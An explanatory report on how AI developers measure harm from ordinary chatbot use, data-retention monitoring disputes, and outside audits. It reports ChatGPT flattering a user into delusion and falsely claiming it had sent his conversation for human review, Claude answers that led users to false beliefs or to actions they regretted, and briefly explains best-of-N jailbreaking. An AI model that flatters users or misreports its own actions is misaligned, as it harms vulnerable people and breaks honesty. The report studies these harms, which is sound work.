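The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. One of the three was Adam Raine, a California teenager who had discussed suicide with the chatbot. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and the company then acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Some of the nearly 50 people might have fallen ill without ChatGPT, and it's impossible to tell how many from reported cases alone. Only OpenAI can compare these conversations with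 all the others, which is a reason for it to measure the harm.

By the time the investigation appeared, OpenAI had begun searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and parents could receive alerts about their children.

### The Allan Brooks conversations

Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, spent about 300 hours talking with ChatGPT in 2025, in a conversation of more than a million words. The chatbot encouraged him to believe that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's technological infrastructure was in danger. He freed himself from the delusion after about three weeks, with help from Google's Gemini.

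Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, got Brooks's permission to study the whole transcript. He ran it through safety classifiers that OpenAI had built for its research with MIT and then released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks showed "unwavering agreement", and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique. Adler told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

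Adler's test shows that the tools existed and could detect the pattern, but not that OpenAI had a score for this conversation and ignored it. Landymore notes that the company hadn't said whether it was using the classifiers. Adler also tested a transcript that he already knew had gone wrong. Without scores for ordinary conversations, it's hard to know how many contented users the same threshold would have flagged, especially at a time when the model was flattering so many people. If scores were high across all conversations, they would have been little help in finding one person in danger but strong evidence that something was wrong with the model.

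Brooks also complained repeatedly. When he asked ChatGPT to report itself, its replies falsely stated that it had sent the conversation to OpenAI for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot couldn't do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. According to Adler, the team sent mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and didn't pass the case to safety staff.

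OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025. He is one of several plaintiffs who say ChatGPT caused mental health crises and deaths. Michigan Public (2026) reports that OpenAI called the cases "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". Members of a support group for people with such experiences mostly describe ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, but some had unsettling encounters with Gemini or Anthropic's Claude.

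### OpenAI counts the users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published on October 27, 2025, gave the company's first estimates of how common these conversations were. The table's last column gives the drop in undesired answers that clinicians found when comparing the updated GPT-5 with GPT-4o on difficult conversations.

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Messages | Drop in undesired answers |
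|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% meant about 560,000 people, and each 0.15% meant 1.2 million. The groups overlap because one person can show more than one sign.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to each kind of conversation, describing the signs of trouble and how the model should and shouldn't respond. Outside mental health experts reviewed the definitions. Staff then analysed a statistical sample of real conversations. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change significantly as its methods improved, and that later figures might not be comparable. It compared the task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate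 test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The announcement doesn't give the detector's error rates, so outsiders can't judge how far off the estimates may be.

The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT did any harm. When a user shows signs of mania in a conversation, the chatbot may have fed a delusion, or the user may already have been ill. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5 to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. Those people could be vulnerable to a flattering chatbot long before they showed signs of psychosis.

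#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI worked with more than 170 clinicians to train the model to recognise distress, calm the conversation and suggest professional help. It moved some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. It estimated that the update cut the share of answers in real traffic that fell short of its standards by about 65% each for mental health and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance.

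It also began using difficult test conversations. On those about mental health, automated graders judged 92% of the new model's answers acceptable, up from 27% for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that staff built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly, so the scores are weak evidence of how often the models fail in normal use. The clinicians who rated answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77% of the time.

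A company that evaluates its own fixes has reason to judge them generously. In a post quoted in Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Adler warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them. In this case, though, outsiders also found improvement. Common Sense Media and a team of Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over long conversations like the one in which Brooks got into trouble.

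The most lasting change may be to OpenAI's testing procedures. The company said it would add emotional reliance, and mental health emergencies other than suicide, to the standard safety tests for future models, so that staff can check for these problems without waiting for strange emails.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a newer estimate of how many users are in distress. In September 2026 it instead released MentalHealthBench, a test developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) says most earlier evaluations focused on emergencies, which left a gap in knowledge about how models handle everyday stress or a difficult relationship. The test measures how well models answer, so it doesn't show how many people need help. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users. If the 2025 rates still held, about 700,000 of them would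 show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, but confirming that would require a new estimate.

### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

The most ambitious published search for harm from ordinary use comes from Anthropic. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for what they call disempowerment, in which a conversation leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that aren't really their own, or act against their values.

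A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the team mostly measured the potential for harm. For example, Claude might confirm a user's belief in a government plot, which could distort the user's view of reality. Or a user might ask Claude to decide whether a partner is a bad person, or to write every romantic message the user sends. The team rated the potential for each kind of harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. They also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: emotional attachment, dependence, vulnerability, and a habit of treating the AI as an authority.

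The work went through four stages:

1. A small, cheap model discarded conversations that had almost no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical tasks. It also discarded those in which the user had malicious intent.
2. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for severity. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it also looked for evidence that harm had occurred, such as a user's regret.
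3. The same model wrote short descriptions of what the user and Claude had done.
4. Clio grouped the descriptions and summarised each group.

The first stage matters for the critics' argument because the team deliberately removed malicious users, the people abuse investigators usually look for, and studied everyone else.

Severe potential for a distorted view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The team calculated that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds of severe potential were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user.

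Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health and wellness, but in fewer than 1% of those on software development. Since software made up around 40% of all conversations, an overall average understates the problem for people who ask about their private lives.

The team also found signs that some of this harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The team considers these figures a lower bound, because a person who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

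#### Users liked the harmful conversations

To look further back, the team analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over that year, particularly after May 2025. The rise began around the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the team couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

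Users gave more thumbs up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, and to those in which they had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their values, probably because many of them had noticed and regretted it. A developer that relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly from people who know that something went wrong. OpenAI had the same problem in April 2025, when users preferred the flattering model.

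The team then checked whether training would correct the problem. Developers often use a preference model, which scores answers, to steer a chatbot towards the ones people want. The team wrote 360 prompts to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated 32 answers to each, and used a standard preference model to select among them. This didn't reduce the share of disempowering answers or raise it much. The prompts were artificial, but the result suggests that developers can't count on ordinary training to remove a harm they haven't specifically targeted.

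#### How reliable are the numbers?

Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a moderate case rated as severe would still meet it. At rates below one in a thousand, a few such mistakes could change the result considerably. The team warns against treating the rates as precise. The first stage also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

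The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a person who came back every day for a month. They covered only consumer use of Claude.ai and expect rates to differ at other companies. The study is more convincing as evidence that these harms occur and cluster in certain subjects than as a measurement of how often they occur.

### Does a harm need a name before anyone measures it?

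These studies show that developers do sometimes look for ordinary harm. Anthropic chose to publish unflattering figures about its own chatbot, and its categories of harm cover much more than the delusions reported in the news. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral student in New York who has tested several companies' models on delusional conversations, told 404 Media that he was somewhat sympathetic to the developers. He doubted that they had anticipated such harms, and he credited Anthropic and OpenAI with real effort to reduce them.

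A narrower criticism still stands, which is that developers measure a harm only after somebody has described it. The tools encourage this. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026) explains that a study with Anthropic Insights, the new name for Clio, starts from a question that a researcher writes. If nobody asks about a particular harm, it isn't measured. The tool can reveal an unexpected topic, but a person has to recognise that the topic involves harm.

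Outsiders depend even more on known cases. MIT Media Lab's *The Chatbot Delusion Crisis* describes a team that, lacking better data, built more than 2,000 simulated scenarios from 18 public cases. Such simulations can show a lot about how a known harm develops, but they are unlikely to uncover one that nobody has reported.

Different people can also ask different questions about the same records. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies of about 250,000 conversations. A Stanford laboratory found that in over half of these conversations, people gave Claude work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. Anthropic said the groups had pursued research it wouldn't have thought to design.

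Yet a lack of names for these harms can't fully explain what happened at OpenAI. Researchers had described sycophancy by 2021, and OpenAI's staff had debated emotional dependence on chatbots the year before. Krueger told the New York Times that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." By early 2025 OpenAI also had the classifiers, but it had no team whose job was to run them on real conversations and act on the results.

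Insurers have long used the term "upcoding" for billing that claims a more serious condition or a more complex service than the facts support. Neither OpenAI's estimates nor Anthropic's study covers it. Distress was also easier to find, because the people in trouble were writing to the chatbot themselves, whereas a patient with an inflated bill takes no part in the exchange between the scribe software and the model.

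## The case for keeping customers' data out of the developer's sight

OpenAI could estimate how many of its users were in distress only because it had their conversations. A search for inflated medical bills would also need some access to what clinics send, and hospitals object that this text isn't theirs to share freely. A patient who tells a doctor about a drinking problem expects the hospital to let very few other people learn of it. Banks and law firms make the same objection on behalf of their clients.

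### Why a hospital might refuse

Many of these organisations work under rules about who may see certain records. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, which draws on talks with more than 100 customers, mentions privileged legal papers, non-public information and drug-safety reports. Anthropic argues that it is still useful to have a person check what an automated system flags. Many customers replied that this person must be one of their own employees, because they had already trained and cleared staff for such work.

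Those employees may also do the job better. A hospital reviewer who doubts a note can open the patient's chart, look up the test results and ask the doctor. A reviewer at an AI company has only the prompt and the response, and could easily mistake an accurate note about a complicated patient for an exaggerated one.

Each extra company that stores the data adds work and risk. The customer has to tell its clients about the new company, amend contracts and satisfy rules on storage and auditing. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, Anthropic and eight members of a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks spent months trying to settle who holds the data and the encryption keys, and "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look".

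If a company stores customers' data, thieves can steal it and courts can demand it. In the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that, according to OpenAI, the order did not affect customers with zero data retention because the company had never stored their data. This is the best evidence for the hospitals' position, because the order stopped OpenAI from keeping its promise to delete text later but did not affect its promise never to store it.

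Government demands are a smaller worry. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations from January to June 2026, which is very few for a service with more than a billion users. The count doesn't separate businesses from consumers, so a hospital can't use it to estimate its own risk.

Customers also don't trust the developer to decide what counts as harmful. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that Anthropic alone sets the scope and sensitivity of its safeguards, without any real public governance. A law firm that lets Anthropic read "harmful" text accepts a definition of "harmful" that Anthropic can change.

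The objection is weaker if it rests on the claim that the law forbids developers to look. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, lets a supplier handle patient information under a business associate agreement. A November 2024 version of OpenAI's agreement let the company use that information for its own "proper management and administration" and to meet its legal responsibilities, which might well cover a search for abuse. Anthropic offers its most capable models to health customers with 30 days of storage. So when a developer can't see patients' notes, the reason is usually a contract term that the developer and its customer could agree to change.

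The patient's interests can also conflict. Someone who doesn't want strangers to read about their drinking problem may still want somebody to notice that the clinic billed for an examination that never happened.

### OpenAI's settings, one by one

OpenAI offers its API customers several levels of privacy. Under the default setting, it usually keeps abuse monitoring logs for 30 days, but it may keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people from harm.

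Customers whom OpenAI approves for Modified Abuse Monitoring have their content removed from OpenAI's abuse logs. Some features still have to store text to work, such as when a firm uploads a file for the model to consult. OpenAI calls this stored text "application state". A customer can therefore have text on OpenAI's servers that never enters the abuse logs.

Zero data retention removes content from the logs in the same way and also stops OpenAI from storing responses through its main text services, even if the customer's software is set to store them. The safety classifiers still run. Under all these arrangements, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review them, because US law requires it to report such material.

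Private Safety Processing is meant to detect misuse that is spread over many requests. In its version for customers with zero data retention, the stored text stays in the customer's own cloud storage. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a consulting firm's summary of OpenAI's technical guide, explains how the records get there. Together with OpenAI's own description, it gives this sequence:

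1. A safety classifier picks out an exchange that looks risky, or a sampling rule selects one regardless of its content.
2. OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and the response and writes them to the customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where they expire after 30 days. The customer must not delete them sooner.
3. OpenAI keeps an index entry that records where the text is, but no copy.
4. Automated systems examine related exchanges together and look for a pattern.
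5. If they find one, the customer receives a full alert. OpenAI receives only the category of the problem and its severity.

In the other version, which OpenAI now calls Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, the encrypted text sits on servers that OpenAI manages. When it previewed the system, OpenAI promised that the customer would control the keys and that OpenAI's staff would have no copy. Its current documentation excludes the text from human review "unless required by applicable law". This is a weaker promise than the first unless the customer also holds the key, because OpenAI couldn't read text it can't decrypt, even for a court.

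Of the alternatives to OpenAI's default logs, Safety Retention gives its staff the most access to customers' data, though less than the default logs do. OpenAI can impose it by preventing a customer from using particular models under zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring, if it decides that this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then store whatever its classifiers flag as a possible breach of its rules, and its staff may read it. OpenAI can impose Private Retention in a similar way, and in both cases it must tell the customer in writing beforehand.

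### What the health contracts require

A scribe company that handles patient information couldn't accept the 30-day retention default. Under the November 2024 agreement, it could use OpenAI's API for patient data only with zero retention. Terms that OpenAI (2026) posted on January 8 allowed health use of the API only for accounts with zero data retention or Modified Abuse Monitoring. Both options kept the notes out of the abuse logs. Because of OpenAI's own conditions, its investigators couldn't see the text they would have needed to study exaggerated notes, even if a clinic didn't mind being monitored.

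OpenAI's *HIPAA Implementation and Configuration Guide* (March 27, 2026) allowed the company to scan patient text automatically and keep the results indefinitely, so investigators still had some information. The results included the type of classifier, the date, the number of flags and the confidence scores, but no excerpt or summary of the text. If the scores indicated persistent or serious violations, OpenAI could suspend the customer or end the agreement.

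The newer settings loosened the January condition. Once OpenAI has set up a health customer's account with Private Retention or Safety Retention, the customer can send patient information through the eligible services even though OpenAI stores some of it. The developer may therefore have data to examine even under a contract for health data. But OpenAI applies these settings to specific customers as exceptions, and hasn't presented them as a way to study medical notes.

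Hospitals accept storage in some products. Under the March guide, a hospital that uses ChatGPT Enterprise with patient information lets OpenAI keep the content for as long as the contract lasts, unless the hospital chooses a shorter period or its staff delete the conversations. The API customers mainly avoided having their content logged for OpenAI's abuse reviewers.

Customers who keep their data out of the developer's sight also take on responsibility for their users' conduct. Customers with Modified Abuse Monitoring or zero data retention must make sure their users follow OpenAI's rules, and health customers must set up their own tools to monitor their users. The 2024 agreement also required customers to test the model's accuracy for their purpose, to tell the clinics they serve about its limitations, and to let only qualified people use it for work such as billing. OpenAI disclaimed responsibility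 for its customers' billing, coding and claims.

For an AI scribe, this makes the software firm the main monitor of the clinics. The firm has the records to monitor them, but it depends on those clinics for its income.

### The dispute of 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic decided it could no longer offer its strongest models without storing what customers sent. A rule that took effect on June 9 required it to keep prompts and responses for 30 days when businesses used Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a model restricted to approved partners. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations, but the rule overrode zero-retention agreements that some businesses had negotiated.

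Anthropic's reason was that some misuse shows up only across many requests. One example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through. Other examples come from spying by governments.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, as did the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret problems and would have had to let Anthropic store them. The Financial Times story *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* cites Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, as saying that data retention rules had hampered the model's adoption. He attributed the rules to the Trump administration, whereas Anthropic presents them as its own safety measure. Fable faced other obstacles too, since the US government had limited its release in June and both OpenAI's competing model and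 Anthropic's own Opus 5 were cheaper.

In a report on its models' risks, which ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) dates to August 14, Anthropic acknowledged that it expected customers used to zero retention to dislike the rule. It warned that it might lose business unless its competitors adopted similar rules. Anthropic accepted that risk, so it probably believes that the stored data help it catch attackers. The risk also explains why the rule was hard to sustain alone.

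Five days later, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It said "some recent frontier-model deployments" had forced customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, and promised to continue offering zero data retention. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers and planned a broader release in September, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

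In September, less than three months after its 30-day retention rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which let customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own keys. While they waited for the system, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* called this a reversal, which it was for eligible customers, at least until the new system was ready. The 30-day rule remained the default for everyone else.

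#### Where things stand now

OpenAI began releasing Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on September 22. By early November, its documentation listed both versions among its settings and referred customers to a technical white paper. Customers still need OpenAI's approval, and those who hold the data themselves must also set up the storage and meet other technical requirements. A large bank can meet these requirements more easily than a small medical software firm.

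The system also doesn't extend to personal accounts. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that the data settings for consumer versions of ChatGPT didn't change. A doctor who pastes a note into a personal account gets none of these protections, and OpenAI's health contracts don't cover such accounts.

Anthropic is further behind. After it released Fable 5.2 on November 9, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still described Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as a system that would arrive in phases. Thirty days of storage remains the default for Fable 5.2, and Anthropic must expressly authorise any exception. Anthropic warns on its application page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, that filling in the form doesn't guarantee access. Neither company appears to have published how many customers use its system.

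The temporary exception lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention only for "their own internal business applications". A hospital that builds a medical notes tool for its own doctors might qualify. A scribe company that sells to hundreds of clinics would need separate terms with Anthropic before it could offer them the same arrangement.

### How the systems compare

The table compares the two versions of OpenAI's system with Anthropic's new system and its standard rule.

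| | OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, Private Retention | Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Anthropic, standard 30-day rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where stored text sits | Customer's cloud storage | OpenAI's servers, encrypted | Customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | Anthropic's or the cloud provider's servers |
| What software analyses | Each exchange, then flagged and sampled ones together | Each exchange, then flagged and sampled ones together | A rolling window of traffic | Each exchange, then the stored text |
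| Harms that trigger a signal | OpenAI's examples: repeated probing of safeguards, coordinated accounts, disguised threats, agents that ignore an order to stop | The same examples | Cyber and biological misuse, stolen or leaked credentials, possibly others | Content that Anthropic's systems judge harmful |
| Who receives the signal | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer | Anthropic or the cloud provider |
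| Who may read the text | Customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | No OpenAI reviewer, unless the law requires it | Customer's staff; no Anthropic reviewer if the customer chooses fully automated review | Approved reviewers, for flagged text |

Neither company names billing fraud among the harms its new system looks for. Anthropic mentions fraud as a typical abuse it has seen on its models, but the signals it lists for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are cyber misuse, biological misuse and stolen credentials. Anthropic introduces the list with "including", so it isn't complete. Still, both companies designed their systems mainly against cyberattacks. The customers who helped Anthropic wanted protection from attackers, and few of them would have asked for a tool to check their own invoices.

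A fraud category might also achieve little without a definition of what to look for. A classifier may flag a request to write malicious code, but a doctor's note describing an examination looks the same whether or not the doctor did it.

### Does finding a pattern require stored text?

Anthropic says it can't detect the most sophisticated misuse if it analyses each exchange separately and discards it at once. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives an example from OpenAI's side of the dispute, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. Each question could come from an honest researcher, but together they may point to a planned attack.

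This argument is sound but limited, and the companies don't really disagree about it. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), observed that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing something. In his view the dispute is about who keeps the evidence. Under its June rule, Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted to leave the evidence with the customer and keep only the alert. Even OpenAI's zero-retention version depends on 30 days of stored text, which the customer keeps.

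But a system may not need to store the text. OpenAI already keeps its classifiers' scores for health customers. Dates and scores alone would show that an account had triggered a cyberattack classifier 40 times in a week. They would also reveal an attacker who rewords a blocked request hundreds of times, provided the classifier recognises most of the attempts. Scores are much less useful when each request looks innocent, as in the example about remote access.

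Old scores also cover only the harms that somebody thought to check for when the text came in. If an investigator suspects in November that a scribe has been inventing examinations, they need the notes from October, because that month's scores for cyberattacks won't help.

OpenAI's choice to store only flagged and sampled exchanges has a cost of its own. Imagine that an attacker spreads a plan over 20 requests, that none of them looks risky by itself, and that the sampling rule keeps 1% of all requests. (The 1% is an assumption for illustration.) The chance that the system stores at least two of the 20, the minimum for connecting them, is

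1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.017,

or less than 2%. The system would therefore depend almost entirely on its classifiers to notice that something was odd about the separate requests. Anthropic's rolling window seems better suited to such a case, if it covers all of a customer's traffic.

Sampling works far better for detecting gradual changes in medical notes. If a software firm produced 100,000 notes a month, a 1% sample would contain about 1,000. That would be enough to show that the average note had grown by a fifth since spring, or that it listed more diagnoses. A system could even measure each note as it passed through, add the numbers to a monthly total and discard the text, so that it stored only a few totals for each clinic.

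Some checks don't require storing customers' data. When an AI scribe drafts a medical note, the prompt contains the transcript and the response contains the draft. A classifier could compare the two and flag any examination in the draft that nobody mentioned in the transcript. It would sometimes flag examinations that did happen, since doctors don't say aloud everything they do. But zero data retention wouldn't prevent the check, because OpenAI's systems already scan each exchange before discarding it.

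The retention dispute therefore matters less for medical billing than for cyberattacks. Developers could look for unsupported sentences and rising averages without storing patients' notes. They would need stored text to reconstruct a particular case, but 30 days of storage would seldom be long enough.

### What automated review keeps private

Both companies present automated review as a way to protect customers' secrets while catching misuse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that "our employees can't see it" is a different promise from "our systems can't see it". To search for patterns, software that the developer wrote has to decrypt and read the text, wherever it is stored.

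The benefit to patients depends on what they fear. Someone who would be embarrassed if a stranger read about their drinking problem gains a great deal when only software reads the note. Patients who fear a thief or a court gain less. With the customer-held versions, the hospital must now protect up to 30 days of encrypted conversations in its own storage. Neither company had addressed by early September whether a party suing the AI company could obtain those records.

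An alert's category and severity also reveal something about a customer's confidential work, though far less than a conversation does. If OpenAI learns that a law firm has triggered a severe alert in a particular category, it may be able to guess what one of the firm's clients is doing.

Automated review also shifts the burden of mistakes to customers. Anthropic's classifier flagged a harmless résumé, an error a human reader would spot at once. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's staff can't open the text to check. They may act on the signal alone, and the customer then has to investigate and decide whether to share confidential material to appeal. A hospital that studies dangerous infections might have to choose between losing access to the model and showing OpenAI its research.

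Engineers can make the privacy promise easier to check. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, recommends confidential computing, which processes data inside a protected part of the hardware, and remote attestation, which lets a customer verify what software is running there. These methods can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali also names remaining problems, including appeals, incident response, and software updates. After each update, a customer who verified the old monitoring software has to trust or verify the new version.

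In early September neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since issued its white paper, which helps experts understand the design, but a developer's description of its own system can't replace an inspection. The claim that automated review preserves privacy is more convincing if it means that fewer people read customers' text than if it means that the developer learns nothing or that nobody else could obtain the records.

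### When the customer is the wrongdoer

Sending a flag to the customer works well when the customer wants to catch the person responsible. A bank will want to know if somebody has stolen an employee's password. A software firm may also want to know if one of the clinics it serves is using its product to plan a cyberattack, and it can find the culprit faster than OpenAI could because it knows its clinics.

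Inflated bills are different because the customer may profit from them. A scribe company could instruct the model to describe every visit in the detail required for a higher payment, then advertise the extra revenue to clinics. If a monitoring system detected this, the full alert would go to that same company. Its staff could dismiss the alert as a false alarm, and nobody outside the company would have the text to prove otherwise.

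OpenAI's design offers some protection, because OpenAI receives the category and severity itself and can suspend the account. Its index might also show that records had disappeared early. But OpenAI would have to read some notes to tell deliberate exaggeration from a badly written template. The customer decides which notes to share, so a dishonest firm would pick the good ones.

Anthropic's design leaves more to the customer. Flags go directly to the customer, "and their people take it from there". The announcement doesn't make clear whether Anthropic also gets a copy. For customers with temporary zero data retention, Anthropic says its usage rules, real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply, so it could still act, but only on what it could detect at the moment of the request.

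Safety Retention could resolve the deadlock at OpenAI, since it lets the company's staff read flagged text. But OpenAI may use it only against "severe risk activity", which may not include padding a bill. OpenAI must also notify the customer in writing beforehand, so a dishonest customer would have time to change its instructions to the model.

An employee could still complain, but OpenAI's guide forbids health customers and their users from including patient information in a support request, even in a screenshot. A nurse who noticed that the scribe kept recording examinations that hadn't taken place could describe the problem in general terms but couldn't attach the notes that showed it.

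## The case for checks by outsiders

A scribe company that receives an alert about its own notes decides whether anything is wrong. Similarly, developers choose which harms from their own models to search for, judge what they find and decide how much to publish. Even where a law requires them to report an incident, they first decide whether the incident qualifies, as OpenAI describes in its account of how it complies.

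Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, object that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. They don't expect more openness alone to solve this, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Readers of a developer's published test results usually can't tell the exact conditions of the tests or whether the developer left out bad results. Steven Adler, who ran OpenAI's own classifiers on the Allan Brooks conversation, is one of the paper's many authors.

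Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, go further and call self-evaluation "structurally incapable of ensuring safety". The evaluators work for a company that wants to release the model, so they tend to design tests that confirm it is ready. Most are adult technical professionals, who look for the failures they can imagine. They also test at intervals, while the ways people use the model keep changing.

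"Incapable" is too strong, since Anthropic found and published unflattering figures about its own chatbot. But the point about imagination applies well to medical billing. A team of engineers may never ask whether a note supports a higher payment than the visit justified, a question that a hospital's billing staff would ask at once. Williams and Scurrell add that much of the harm among working adults comes from their authority to act on a model's mistakes. Tests that grade each answer for unsafe content miss this harm, because a mistaken sentence about a knee examination is safe text until a doctor signs it and a clinic bills for it.

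Deployers don't reliably do the monitoring that developers leave undone. Williams and Scurrell cite a survey in which fewer than half of organisations monitored the AI systems they were using, and only 9% of small firms did.

### The comparison with drug safety

People who want outside checks often point to medicines. Trials before approval can't reveal every slow or rare effect, so regulators keep collecting evidence once a drug is on sale. A doctor who sees an unexpected reaction can report it without asking the manufacturer's permission.

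Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, use this comparison but warn that monitoring has worked unevenly in other industries. In healthcare, incident reporting works best when standard corrective actions follow. In transport, boards that investigate accidents have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries. Reports do little good unless someone has the power and money to act on them.

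The comparison with drugs also fails in two ways that matter for billing. A patient's record lists the drug and the dose, but a bill doesn't normally list the scribe or the model behind it, and the patient may not know the clinic used a scribe. A drug also stays the same from month to month, while a developer can update its model and a software firm can rewrite its instructions. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

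People who could report a harm may also have a reason not to. A patient with a rash and the doctor who prescribed the drug both want the rash to go away. But an inflated bill looks like any other bill, and the clinic best placed to report it keeps the money.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) opens with cases such as a $25.6 million scam and an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The victims of such events have good reason to report them once they find out, but a patient who pays $20 too much may never notice.

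Even in medicine, regulators have not extended the drug model very far to AI. Williams and Scurrell cite research showing that only 9% of the AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration include a plan for surveillance after release. Software that only drafts notes may not count as a medical device.

### What the law requires now

The European Union and California both require developers to report some incidents. The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for "high-risk" systems, meaning AI used in regulated goods or in sensitive fields such as hiring.

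Developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act by signing a voluntary code of practice, whose safety rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. These duties have applied since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could not begin enforcing them, by demanding information or recalling a model, until August 2, 2026.

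The high-risk rules apply mainly to the provider, usually the firm that built the product. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 serious incident reporting deployer guide* explains that the provider reports serious incidents to a national authority, and deployers must warn the provider if they think the system poses a risk. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting* lists the reporting deadlines, which depend on the incident's severity.

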